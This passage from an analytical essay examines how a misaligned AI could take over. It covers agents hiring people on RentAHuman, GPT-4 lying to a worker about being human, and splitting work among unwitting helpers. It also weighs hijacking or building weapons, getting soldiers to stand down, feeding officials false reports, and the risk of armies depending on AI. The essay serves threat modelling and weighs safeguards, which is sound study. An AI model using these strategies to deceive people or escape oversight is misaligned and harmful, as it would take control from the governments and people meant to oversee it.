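The transcript therefore supports the narrower but still uncomfortable claim that, in 2023, a model that couldn't use a website without help could write a job advertisement, deal politely with a stranger for an hour and settle the stranger's doubts with a lie. ARC's staff did the parts it couldn't. Models have since learned to operate a browser themselves. A name and a bank card are still harder for them to get, because of the identity checks that also held models back in RepliBench.

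### RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built it in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February 2026. By the next morning they had 130 applicants. Workers list their skills and hourly rate in a profile. An agent can search the profiles, post a job and release the payment through software, without anyone opening the website.

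Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and newspapers described a new kind of economy. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentioned jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. It also cited an earlier warning that AI without a body could still be dangerous if it paid humans to act for it.

#### What 303 listings showed

In the most careful early study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. Each researcher separately judged which listings looked abusive.

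Of the 303 listings, 99 came through the software channels meant for agents and 204 through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar call this third a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also operate a website. The share posted by AI employers could be smaller, though, since a person can write a script that posts jobs or tell an assistant to do it. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them. Software almost certainly sent those, but their timing doesn't show who wanted the work done. The share from software channels was also highest at the launch and fell to about 24 per cent after the first five days, as one would expect if enthusiasts were trying out something new.

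A few listings do read as if an agent wrote them. One offered $90 for a robot shell design, with the explanation "I need a body." Another was for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular person outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this second job as a complete path from software to the physical world. It could equally have been a joke between friends, and they say they can't rule out a human behind such accounts.

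The paper's text reports 50,953 applications from workers, but its table of applications by channel adds up to 29,953. The table is more likely to be right, because its percentages match its totals. Either way, the average listing attracted at least about 100 applicants, and the median was 29. The median pay was $25 per worker.

Very few of those applicants got a job. The paper reports that 295 of 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, were filled or partly filled, which its own table contradicts:

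| Status on 20 February | Listings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partially filled | 9 |

Only 85 listings fall into the last three rows. The 295 must be a count of workers, since a single listing can offer hundreds of places and, according to the paper, 194 of the 295 came from nine listings. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, so customers had filled about 2.4 per cent of them. The paper's other figure is 0.8 per cent, but either way nearly every place was empty. Semafor's "more than 11,000 job ads" were probably places too, because the site's home page described its 12,049 places as jobs.

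Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some customers were taking work without paying for it. Applicants often do a small task to prove that they can, and the customer can then close the listing without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job by following an Instagram page as the listing requested, sent proof, and heard nothing. But this was a single attempt, and a customer who lost interest and closed an unused listing would leave the same record.

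#### Whether anybody got paid

The German newspaper *Die Zeit* investigated the platform. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a retelling of the investigation by the software company Artificial Studio, says that the researcher Christopher Helm found the platform's internal data unprotected and downloaded it. Every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and two thirds of the rest gave no details about the person. The journalist, Eva Wolfangel, also traced three people who had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them. All three admitted that they had approached the bot themselves, on a different website.

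Zero completed jobs is hard to reconcile with 295 filled places in the same month. The zeros may have covered only direct bookings of a person, which the platform handles separately from applications to a listing. A filled place also needn't mean finished or paid work. Semafor mentions a *Wired* report of an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver beer when it noticed the supply was low. If that job went through the platform, at least one person was paid. It is safest to conclude that very few jobs, or none, were completed in the first weeks.

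A *Wired* reporter's experience is consistent with this. The reporter looked for work on the site for two days in early February and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

Artificial Studio's conclusion that RentAHuman was just a scheme to resell a valuable web address now looks less likely to be right. It was based on a post in which Liteplo joked or boasted about the domain. The start-up investor Y Combinator accepted the company for its spring 2026 programme, and in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* the company describes collecting data for robotics firms and experimenting with a laundromat managed by an AI. These are the company's own claims, but it would have little reason to experiment with a laundromat if it only wanted to sell its name.

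#### The position in October 2026

By October some people were certainly getting paid. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, found a person who had earned $70 for standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read, "An AI hired me for this job." The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler had actually placed the order, to see how the site worked.

Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, looked at 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by humans, 72 by agents or bots, and 31 by "other". YeckehZaare warned that the public data cannot confirm these labels. In February they were almost useless, because 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including at least 96 of the 99 that came through software. The true share from agents in October could therefore be higher than 9 per cent. But Liteplo, who has a commercial reason to say otherwise, also told Pérez Colomé that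 humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

The number of workers on RentAHuman seems to have levelled off. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gave the total as more than 776,000 in July, and the platform's undated home page, *Hire humans for any task*, has 787,000 profiles. Some users report that they received hardly any offers or had trouble collecting their money (Parolari, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, 2026).

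### Many workers and few AI employers

If Helm was right about the duplicates, there were really fewer than 100,000 workers in February. Perhaps 33,000 of them had filled in their profiles, which would still have been more than a hundred for each listing. So the finding that people are willing holds even though most of the profiles were fake.

People also applied for work that should have worried them. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted abusive listings into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, checking up on places or people, fake activity on social media, getting past login security, and abuse of referral schemes. Three of the listings for account fraud, impersonation and getting past login security drew 72, 79 and 87 applications, well above the median. The six categories contain 35 listings, but the paper's test of its screening rules refers to 51, so abusive listings made up between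 12 and 17 per cent of the total. An earlier study that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found such abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, so by that measure abuse was no more common on the market designed for machines.

Over 90 per cent of the February listings could be done remotely, and only 14 or 25 (the paper's count and percentage disagree) required someone to be in a particular place. About half of the abusive listings in the six categories called for using a worker's name, accounts or identity documents. A customer who can already do most things through a computer mainly lacks an identity that online services will accept, and a misaligned AI would be in much the same position.

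The shortage of AI employers in 2026 reflects what the owners of agents wanted. It is very weak evidence about what a misaligned AI with its own money could do. An agent in 2026 usually works for a person or company, as JURIST notes of the agents on RentAHuman, and an owner who wants a parcel collected can arrange it directly. Few agents have their own money or a reason to spend it on physical errands. A misaligned AI that did have money wouldn't need RentAHuman, since it could look for workers on a site meant for humans, as GPT-4 did.

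An AI that could pay would probably have applicants within hours for any task that looked harmless, and for some that didn't.

### What people can do without knowing why

A listing in Porto offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did it, though the listing gave no reason and the purpose is still unclear.

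Seven of the February listings show something closer to a working system. They asked people to telephone an institution, in one case a public library to confirm its opening hours, and send the answer to an address where a program would collect it. Mehta and Deshkumar think no human read the results. Whoever ran the program could see all the answers together, though each errand would have seemed dull and innocent to the caller.

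An AI could divide a larger project in the same way, so that every worker did something lawful and only the AI knew what the pieces were for. The honest researchers at the Russian front organisation in Latin America worked under roughly this arrangement. It suits small, normal-looking tasks whose results the employer can check from a distance, such as renting an office or receiving and installing equipment. Much of the early work in Karnofsky's story about a lone AI could also be of this kind.

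The arrangement also has weaknesses that the stories tend to leave out. One is unreliability. If a plan needs ten workers and each does the job properly and on time nine times out of ten, all ten succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. Hiring spare workers helps, but each one is another witness. Workers who don't know the purpose of a job also can't adapt it sensibly when something goes wrong, as an informed employee often can.

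Checking the work is another difficulty, because an AI that relies on photographs supplied by its workers is easy to cheat, like the automated judge in the Remote Labor Index tests. Workers could learn to cheat customers who never turn up in person, just as RentAHuman's first customers may have cheated workers.

People hired for some jobs, such as guarding a building against the police or building a weapon, will also start to wonder fairly soon who their employer is. The AI can delay this by dividing the work into smaller tasks, but someone has to put the pieces together, and that person sees more than the others. For that final step, the AI must find a committed ally or do without a human.

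The biggest weakness of using unwitting workers is that they have a strong interest in cooperating once they learn that the police are looking for an AI, unlike allies who have knowingly sided with it. Under the law, the worker may be the only person involved who can be charged. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that workers could become accessories to fraud without realising it. Because workers have this reason to cooperate, they are useful to the AI only until people become alarmed, and nearly useless afterwards. An AI that relied on them would have to complete its takeover, or find other protection, before the first public warning.

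### Identity checks, payment rules and suspicion

RentAHuman invites customers to check a worker's verification before choosing. Verifying the customers would do more for the safety of workers and everyone else. A bank or card company usually does part of this already, and ARC had to complete this step on GPT-4's behalf.

Identity checks make the first proxy very valuable, because once a real person has opened an account and lets an AI use it, the account passes later checks. But the account also ties the AI's activity to someone investigators can find and question. If a lot of money moves through it, the bank may ask questions long before the police do. Identity checks therefore limit how much an AI can do through each proxy more than they prevent it from starting.

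Payment rules can help where an agent has an owner. According to Parolari, RentAHuman's documentation allows a person to supervise and approve an agent's payments. An owner who did this would notice an assistant hiring strangers for no good reason. The rule wouldn't stop an AI that has its own money, particularly on a site where workers receive cryptocurrency, according to Built In.

Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to show accurately whether a listing was posted through software, and to hold risky jobs until a human approves them. They also tested seven simple screening rules, which caught all 51 listings they considered abusive and wrongly flagged one other. They wrote the rules after labelling those same listings, so the test favors the rules, and they expect more careful customers to get past them. Still, they could detect no screening on the platform, and simple rules would have removed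 the most obviously abusive jobs.

Workers' suspicion of AI customers has changed more than the rules have. In 2023, a worker who guessed that the customer was a robot had discovered something the AI needed to hide. On a site with the slogan "Give your AI a body", an AI customer has no need to hide what it is. As AI employers become common, workers will learn as little from knowing that an AI placed an order as from knowing that a company did, and an AI with bad intentions will have less need to lie about being an AI.

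Workers can still be suspicious about the purpose of a job, and this would protect people better, but it is difficult for someone who sees one errand, never meets the other workers and loses the fee by refusing. Staff in an ordinary workplace can discuss their tasks with each other. On a task market, only the platform can compare the errands, because it sees every job that one customer posts. But in February, RentAHuman left a request for 100 new accounts with shared passwords on its site until the listing ended.

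## Turning online power into physical power

An AI with stolen servers, plenty of money and a thousand hired people would still lose its computers if a government sent soldiers to the building that housed them. To take over, it would need armed force of its own or a way to stop others from using theirs. Sceptics dispute this step most, and Jake Steckler makes their most detailed case. Steckler commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, and now studies AI policy at GovAI, a research organisation.

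He takes the recent hacking by AI agents seriously, but doubts that it leads towards AI overthrowing governments by force. For that, an AI would have to want to do it and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He sees three ways it could get past an army, alone or in combination: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting the armed forces to stand down.

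### Taking over existing weapons

The US armed forces have more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. They operate thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. In general, this equipment is operated by people, kept behind locked doors and fences, and not connected to the internet. Steckler's company had about $400 million worth, and he writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

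An AI could hijack only weapons that software controls, and armies don't have many of those yet. Steckler says humans largely pilot the drones advertised as "AI-enabled", and the AI in them is narrow, unlike general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. Somebody also has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and crews load the larger attack drones onto catapults. An AI that seized a fleet of drones in flight would still need people to launch more.

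So this route works only if armed forces first replace much of what they have with machines that an AI can run. Steckler thinks they change too slowly for that to happen suddenly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it decades later. Until 2019, the system for commanding US nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology that nobody could realistically have hacked from another continent.

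An AI might need to control only a small part of an army to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

But the rest of the army usually stays out of a coup because its officers can accept the new rulers, who are often officers themselves. An AI that openly seized a few battalions' worth of drones would probably unite the other soldiers against it. It would do better to act through a general whom the army already respected. It would then have to find such a general and keep him loyal, as with any other human front man.

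### Who decides and who acts today

Most military AI gives people information and advice. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of large datasets and machine learning, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Nine years later, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that most US military AI still consisted of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Steckler drew on interviews and his own service.

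These AI targeting tools greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes on Iran, but the strikes did not bring strategic success. Arquilla (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Choosing targets faster doesn't make a country give in, and an AI that had taken over the targeting system would face the same limit as the generals did.

AI is also starting to do the work of headquarters staff. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system had to build the alternative plans, called courses of action, that staff officers put before a commander (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). Steckler writes that software-only tools are easier to build and scale than drones, though they also run into institutional inertia. An army could therefore rely on AI for much of its planning while people still flew nearly all its aircraft.

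An AI that can't fire weapons can still influence what the people who control them believe. In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Citing the CNN story, Johnstone (2026) writes in *The Real Danger Of AI* that American military planes were apparently already in the air to attack the ship when human intelligence caught the mistake.

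The AI in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) made up the cargo by mistake, but if a misaligned AI had planted the report on purpose, the aircrews would have been its human proxies, even though their aircraft were offline. The incident is therefore closely related to the doomsdays that Biddle calls imaginary, which he says distract the technology industry from this real one. Deceiving soldiers in this way doesn't fit neatly into Steckler's three ways, because the soldiers keep control of their weapons and use them for the AI without knowing it.

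The mistake also shows how independent information protects against this. Somebody had information that hadn't come from the AI, and other people listened in time. If the same model had written every report on the ship, there might have been nothing to contradict it. Turning an army against its own government would also take many false beliefs that lasted for months, whereas sending aircraft after one ship takes only one that lasts a few hours.

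Companies that supply the models have limited influence over how armies use them. According to a Fudan University analysis, which draws on an April 2026 Reuters report, Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It says that autonomous weapons should not use the AI without appropriate human supervision and control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. The military therefore largely decides what counts as appropriate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that people who don't understand why a system recommended a strike cannot meaningfully authorise it. By that standard, requiring human approval for every strike doesn't ensure that humans make the decisions.

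### Building an arsenal

An AI that can't hijack an army could try to build one. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considered Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers, and asked what it would do next.

An AI couldn't simply hire people to build factories for killer robots. Nearly everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the right skills would be hard to find and would eventually realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops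 around the world could produce a lot of rifles, but winning a global war would also take heavy equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligence might think of a better plan.

The most advanced weapons take a long time to build even when nobody has to hide the work. The F-35 took fifteen years with the full support of the world's richest government. AI could shorten the design work, but somebody would still have to make the parts, test them and remake the ones that fail.

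An AI would probably choose something simpler than a fighter jet, such as small drones, which are cheap and already mass-produced. But Steckler found that even the United States couldn't quickly mass-produce autonomous drones, because it would need a huge expansion of manufacturing and substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes don't exist yet. A secret buyer could order the Chinese components but would then depend on suppliers who know what they have shipped and where.

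Robot soldiers are further off. In May 2026, the company Foundation released footage of its humanoid robot, Phantom, loading a mortar. Duncan (2026) writes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the robot "moves gingerly", though the company's founder can picture autonomous weapons in the future.

All this makes it seem unlikely that an AI could build an army in Karnofsky's secret headquarters, though the site might be good for hiding servers. It is a much weaker objection to a scenario like AI 2027, in which two governments want the factories and issue the permits, and the workers are proud to be defending their country. An AI is far more likely to get a big arsenal from people who think the weapons are theirs than to build one in secret.

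### Getting soldiers to stand down

The third way is to get a leader to order the armed forces not to resist, in which case the AI would need no weapons. It might get that order by threatening, blackmailing or persuading the leader, or by taking control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that fighting back seemed too risky.

Armies combine a general duty to obey with a little room for judgement, as Torges (2026) describes in *Single points of failure in military AI command*. Soldiers may question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". This is good protection against an order to fire on parliament, but much weaker against an order to stay in barracks, which hurts nobody at the time and so gives a soldier little reason to refuse.

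But a stand-down order is also easy to reverse. The leader may change his mind, or colleagues may remove him and tell the army to move. While the order stands, the AI has to keep control of that leader and of anyone who might replace him. Coup leaders usually solve this by posting their own soldiers outside the ministries, but an AI on this route has no soldiers.

An AI would have to get hold of nuclear weapons before it could threaten people with them. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, thinks governments are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who run nuclear forces avoid risk and worry about hackers. In his scenario, the AI gets nuclear weapons only after it has taken over a country.

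### What an AI would still need people for

An AI needs electricity, cooled buildings, and chips that wear out and that only a long chain of specialised factories can replace. People do most of the work of providing these. If an AI wrecked society to defeat it, the power would fail and the AI would stop, while many humans would still be alive. The commenter who complained about omniscience made a simple version of this argument, which rules out many violent plans for any AI that wants to survive its victory.

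How strictly it rules them out depends on how well an AI could manage alone. Suppose everyone on Earth died at once, leaving a single human-level AI running on one chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. On the view most optimistic about the AI's prospects, it would do fine. Solar panels can last 30 years, chips may last for decades with maintenance, and the world's houses and data centres are full of spares. Each chip the robots salvaged could run another copy of the AI, and one robot could repair the other. The AI might need a very long time before it could manufacture chips, but it would have no deadline and could use slow, simple machines that no business would pay for.

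Sceptics answer that the electricity grid would fail within days without people to maintain it, and the rest of industry soon afterwards. Solar panels can supply electricity instead if the AI has them ready before the grid fails, but the loss of industry is harder to deal with. The robots in the story would have to strip unfamiliar houses for parts, wire the parts together safely and repair each other for years, with no deliveries from a factory. A robot that loads a mortar gingerly could not do this work, though a skilled electrician with a van could do a lot of it.

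The thought experiment also assumes that nobody opposes the AI. In a real catastrophe, some people would survive and know what had happened, and they could easily find and smash the AI's solar panels. An AI that planned to survive this way would be taking a risk it could avoid by keeping the economy running and letting people go on maintaining the power stations.

Turchin uses the same dependence to distinguish killing everyone from taking over. Only an AI that wants to keep running without humans needs what he calls robotic infrastructure, meaning machines that can do everything people now do to maintain it.

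| Outcome | Does the AI need robots to do people's work? | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People live but lose control of their future | No | It lasts as long as people keep working for it |
| Everyone dies before robots can replace them | No | It stops when the power or the spare parts run out |
| Everyone dies and the AI carries on | Yes, for nearly the whole economy | It can last indefinitely |

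Turchin guesses that robots might need about a year to build the necessary robots, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. That seems fast, since companies with willing workers and government support take several years to build one advanced chip factory. He also thinks the infrastructure would have to become comparable in size to the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

Evidence that robots are clumsy and factories are slow therefore counts mostly against the last row of the table. Takeover itself requires only the first row, where people already do the physical work. Sceptics who show that an AI couldn't do without us also show that it would have a strong reason to keep us alive, but they don't show that we would stay in control.

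### Defeating institutions

An AI that kept people alive would have to deal with the organisations that let them act together, such as governments, armies and intelligence agencies, rather than fight all eight billion people. If those organisations had come under its control or had stopped working, for example because they no longer knew what was going on, individuals who objected would find it hard to do much.

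Stuxnet is a small example. While it was ruining Iran's centrifuges, it fed technicians false readings that made the machines seem to be working normally. An AI that prepared most of what officials read could do something similar on a larger scale. Ministers would go on giving orders, and the reports would show that people had carried them out even when they hadn't.

This version could take 20 years, as rival countries afraid of falling behind hand over more and more work to systems they don't understand. The AI would need patience and a good reputation more than speed.

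States sometimes collapse surprisingly easily. In 2021, most of Afghanistan's army surrendered or went home within weeks. But people can remain dangerous after their state is gone. American forces overthrew the Iraqi government in about three weeks in 2003, then fought insurgents for years, and the insurgents repeatedly attacked power lines and oil pipelines. These attacks were a serious nuisance for the Americans, but they would be much worse for an AI ruler, because it would run in data centres that need electricity. An AI that had defeated the institutions would therefore need either guards for the power lines or a population that didn't realise anything had changed.

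The deception is also hard to keep up, because a false reading on a screen works only until somebody checks the machine in person. Soldiers, tax inspectors and journalists look at the physical world all the time, and a government that received only false reports would soon find facts that contradicted them, as the American military did with the Chinese ship. The plan becomes easier as people do less of this checking themselves.

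### Armies that come to depend on AI

The best reply to Steckler accepts his description of today's armed forces but argues that it will stop being true. The last step of the sequence in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, rests on an argument from her earlier post *Could a company overpower nations?*. She writes that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and that people will likewise increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already rely on AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI to protect it from other countries' AI-run militaries.

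This would be a bad time to discover that the AIs were misaligned. Cotra expects the American and Chinese systems to have similar training, which could give both reasons to undermine human control. The systems might then cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals. She adds that rapid progress could put one company so far ahead that nothing else could defend against its AI, and people might have to rely on "*Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

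Steckler notes that Shulman and Greenblatt have described versions of the same scenario, and that a recent LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, summarises them. Steckler rejects their shared assumption that competition will push armies into a dependence they can't reverse.

Torges gives the clearest explanation of why the dependence would matter, treating an army as a network. An order to take an island starts at the top, and each level breaks it into smaller orders, until someone steers a particular ship to particular coordinates. People at every level can hesitate or refuse, so one corrupt or mistaken commander doesn't automatically move the whole force.

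Machines that always obey would remove this check. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who could have questioned an order. At the next level up, a lead drone would be given a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and would divide the work among a swarm. Torges sees no barrier in principle to automating each higher level of command until one person commands a fully automated force.

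Replacing human commanders with AI would remove the chance that some of them refuse to join an attack on the government. Suppose the attack needs ten units, and each commander independently has an even chance of refusing. All ten would join in about one case in a thousand. If one AI ran all ten units, a single misaligned system would be enough. Real officers watch what the others do, so their choices aren't fully independent, but the choices of ten copies of one model would be much less independent.

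One person's doubts have sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and decided it was false, reasoning that a real attack would have used far more. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, asks what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. An AI might have done as well as Petrov or better, but a misaligned one might have had a reason to choose differently.

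#### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear weapons

Torges points out that nuclear states have long had to protect an overwhelming force that a handful of people control, and suggests three kinds of safeguard for automated armies. The first ensures that weapons act only on genuine orders, for instance by using cryptography to verify the sender. The second limits how much of the force any one part of the system can command. The third checks the orders themselves, by requiring a second person's agreement or by having the machines refuse clearly illegal orders.

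He expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their own control, and often to resist the last, which restricts them. That is fairly good news for protection against misaligned AI, because limiting what any one system can command is probably the most useful safeguard. But this limit works only if the separate commands don't all use the same company's model.

Common Dreams reports on a Pentagon dispute over RASCOM, a single command for robotic and autonomous systems. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, which receives money from weapons contractors, objects that the command could centralise control and make the machines less responsive to the commanders who need them. Another critic wants to spread the machines through the lowest levels of each service. Both are thinking about how to win battles, but their advice would also make it harder for one compromised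 system to turn a large part of the force against its own side.

#### Whether governments would notice

A government that saw a company's AI becoming more powerful than its own army would presumably intervene. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Company leaders account for only about 8 percentage points of that, mainly because a company has to get past a government that can see what is happening and has the means to stop it. These are partly gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, so they aren't estimates of AI takeover.

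A misaligned AI faces this obstacle too. But while a chief executive who wants to rule the country has to hide an ambition that officials know how to look for, officials may welcome a misaligned AI into the army because its developer believes it is safe.

### How much control people hand over, and how fast

Steckler and Torges disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Torges describes what an automated army would be like and why competition favours it, but doesn't say when it would arrive. Steckler says an automated American army is a long way off. Both could be right, in which case takeover by force is more of a worry in the 2040s than in 2028.

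The two sides disagree about how much physical control people will give AI before they have good reason to trust it, and how quickly. Lee, who doubted that an AI could build an army unnoticed, accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He proposes keeping AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure, but concedes that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

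MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which discusses AI and critical infrastructure, criticises optimists for this kind of answer. It argues that they look for a plausible story in which things go well, when they should "play the video forward" from the world as it is, without assuming unlikely good luck.

Armies have been slow to give up old technology such as horses and floppy disks, and Steckler's paper identifies eight kinds of bottleneck that slow their adoption of AI. But the White House wants to "aggressively adopt" AI throughout the armed forces, and the Pentagon has ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The barriers Steckler describes are mostly habits, procedures and a shortage of factories. They were not designed to keep AI under control, and the people in charge are trying to remove them. Steckler also wants to remove some, but he would modernise testing and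 oversight rather than scrap them, and would keep meaningful human authority over the use of force. Removing the barriers would make takeover easier, even if nobody intended that.

War is the most likely thing to lower these barriers. Steckler finds that a total war against an equal opponent, such as China, would reduce most of them, because funding would increase, reviews would be shorter and every level of the army would want whatever worked. This is the weak point in using his evidence against takeover, since Shulman's story and AI 2027 both include a frightened race between the United States and China. In effect, he replies that even then some technical and industrial problems can't be solved quickly. An army would have to redesign its training, supply and doctrine around autonomous drones as well as build them. A short war might end before the army had changed much, so a long war, or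 years of expecting one, would be more dangerous, and an AI that advised both governments could encourage such a war or the expectation of one.

His evidence is also almost entirely American. The US military has been the strongest in the world for decades, and he attributes some of its slowness to that. A country fighting for its survival, or a dictator who trusts machines more than his own officers, might hand over control much sooner. Turchin's scenario needs only one such country at the start, though that country would probably be weaker than the United States, and its neighbours would still have human armies.

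Several proposals aim to slow the handover. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, recommends making semi-autonomous operation the default, with fully autonomous attacks as exceptions tailored to particular missions. It would also require suppliers to document known failures and prove that their systems allow oversight before they win a contract, because the chances of meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Readers of Lee's newsletter suggested rules for civilian machines, such as requiring an on-site operator for every repair robot. Another reader objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, and thought restricting robots' dexterity would be easier.

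Steckler thinks AI safety advocates should concentrate on such measures and talk less about robot coups, which he expects officials to dismiss. Badly controlled military AI is already dangerous, as the Chinese ship showed, and many of the remedies would also help prevent a coup. Cotra's supporters could accept the remedies but still object to Steckler's priorities. A government that worries only about accidents will test whether its AI makes mistakes, but it may not think to test whether an AI that makes very few mistakes is waiting to seize power once the army depends on it.

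## Whether many routes make takeover likelier or many hurdles make it unlikely

How likely a takeover is depends on how well an AI could hack, earn money, persuade people and hire them, and on how these parts combine. People who expect a takeover often say that an AI has many routes and needs only one of them to work. Sceptics reply that every route has many steps, all of which have to work. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual names for the two approaches. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires all of several conditions, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough.

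Both approaches are legitimate, but each can give a wide range of answers. The examples of hurdles, routes and attempts below use invented numbers to show why.

### Four hurdles

Suppose an AI has to clear four hurdles, with a 50 per cent chance at each: keeping hidden copies running, getting enough money, finding human help and getting past an army. If the hurdles are independent, so that clearing one doesn't change its chance of clearing the others, its chance of clearing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

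Now suppose that one fact decides all four hurdles, such as whether the AI is far more capable than the people trying to stop it. An AI with that advantage clears them all, and one without it fails at the first. The chance of clearing any single hurdle is still 50 per cent, but the chance of takeover is now 50 per cent too. Real hurdles probably fall between these extremes.

The correct formula covers both cases:

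P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C)

The later terms are hard to estimate. To judge the last hurdle, we have to imagine a world where an AI already has hidden copies, money and helpers, and nobody has stopped it. The AI in that world is probably more capable, and its opponents less competent, than we would guess today.

Yudkowsky calls the failure to do this *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each an even chance and got about 2 per cent. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages without imagining a Trump who had already won the earlier ones. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chances at about 75 per cent. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*,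 a longer explanation of the idea, this implied roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. People are often reluctant to give a single stage such a high probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus supposes that the story needs eight developments, gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The result is about 4 in 100 billion. But several of the developments he doubts, such as more reliable agents and better memory, are not independent, because they would all become likelier if AI research went well. He also doubted that agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that this development, one of the eight, happened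 within about a year of that date, which would make some of the others likelier.

Marcus's figure is also for the whole story happening as written. As he says, a development that arrives late only delays the timeline. A story can therefore be almost certain to get its dates and details wrong even though something like it is still fairly likely to happen.

### Four routes

Suppose instead that an AI has four independent routes to takeover, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 34 per cent. This is the believers' best argument, because takeover can be a serious risk even when each route is unlikely to work.

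It can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if we slightly overestimate the probability of each of many routes, the total will be far too high. People seldom write down the numbers. They just say that the case is disjunctive, and nobody checks the estimates behind it.

Low-tech routes are also far from independent, because most of them eventually have to get past people with weapons. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of getting that far, and a 20 per cent chance that armies will depend on AI so heavily that it can get past them. Each route then has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one route gets as far as the armies is about 94 per cent, but if the armies stop one route they stop them all, so the total chance of success is 20 per cent of 94 per cent, or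 about 19 per cent. Adding more routes that face the same obstacle can't raise the total above 20 per cent. A second way past armies could therefore make takeover much more likely than a tenth way to steal money would.

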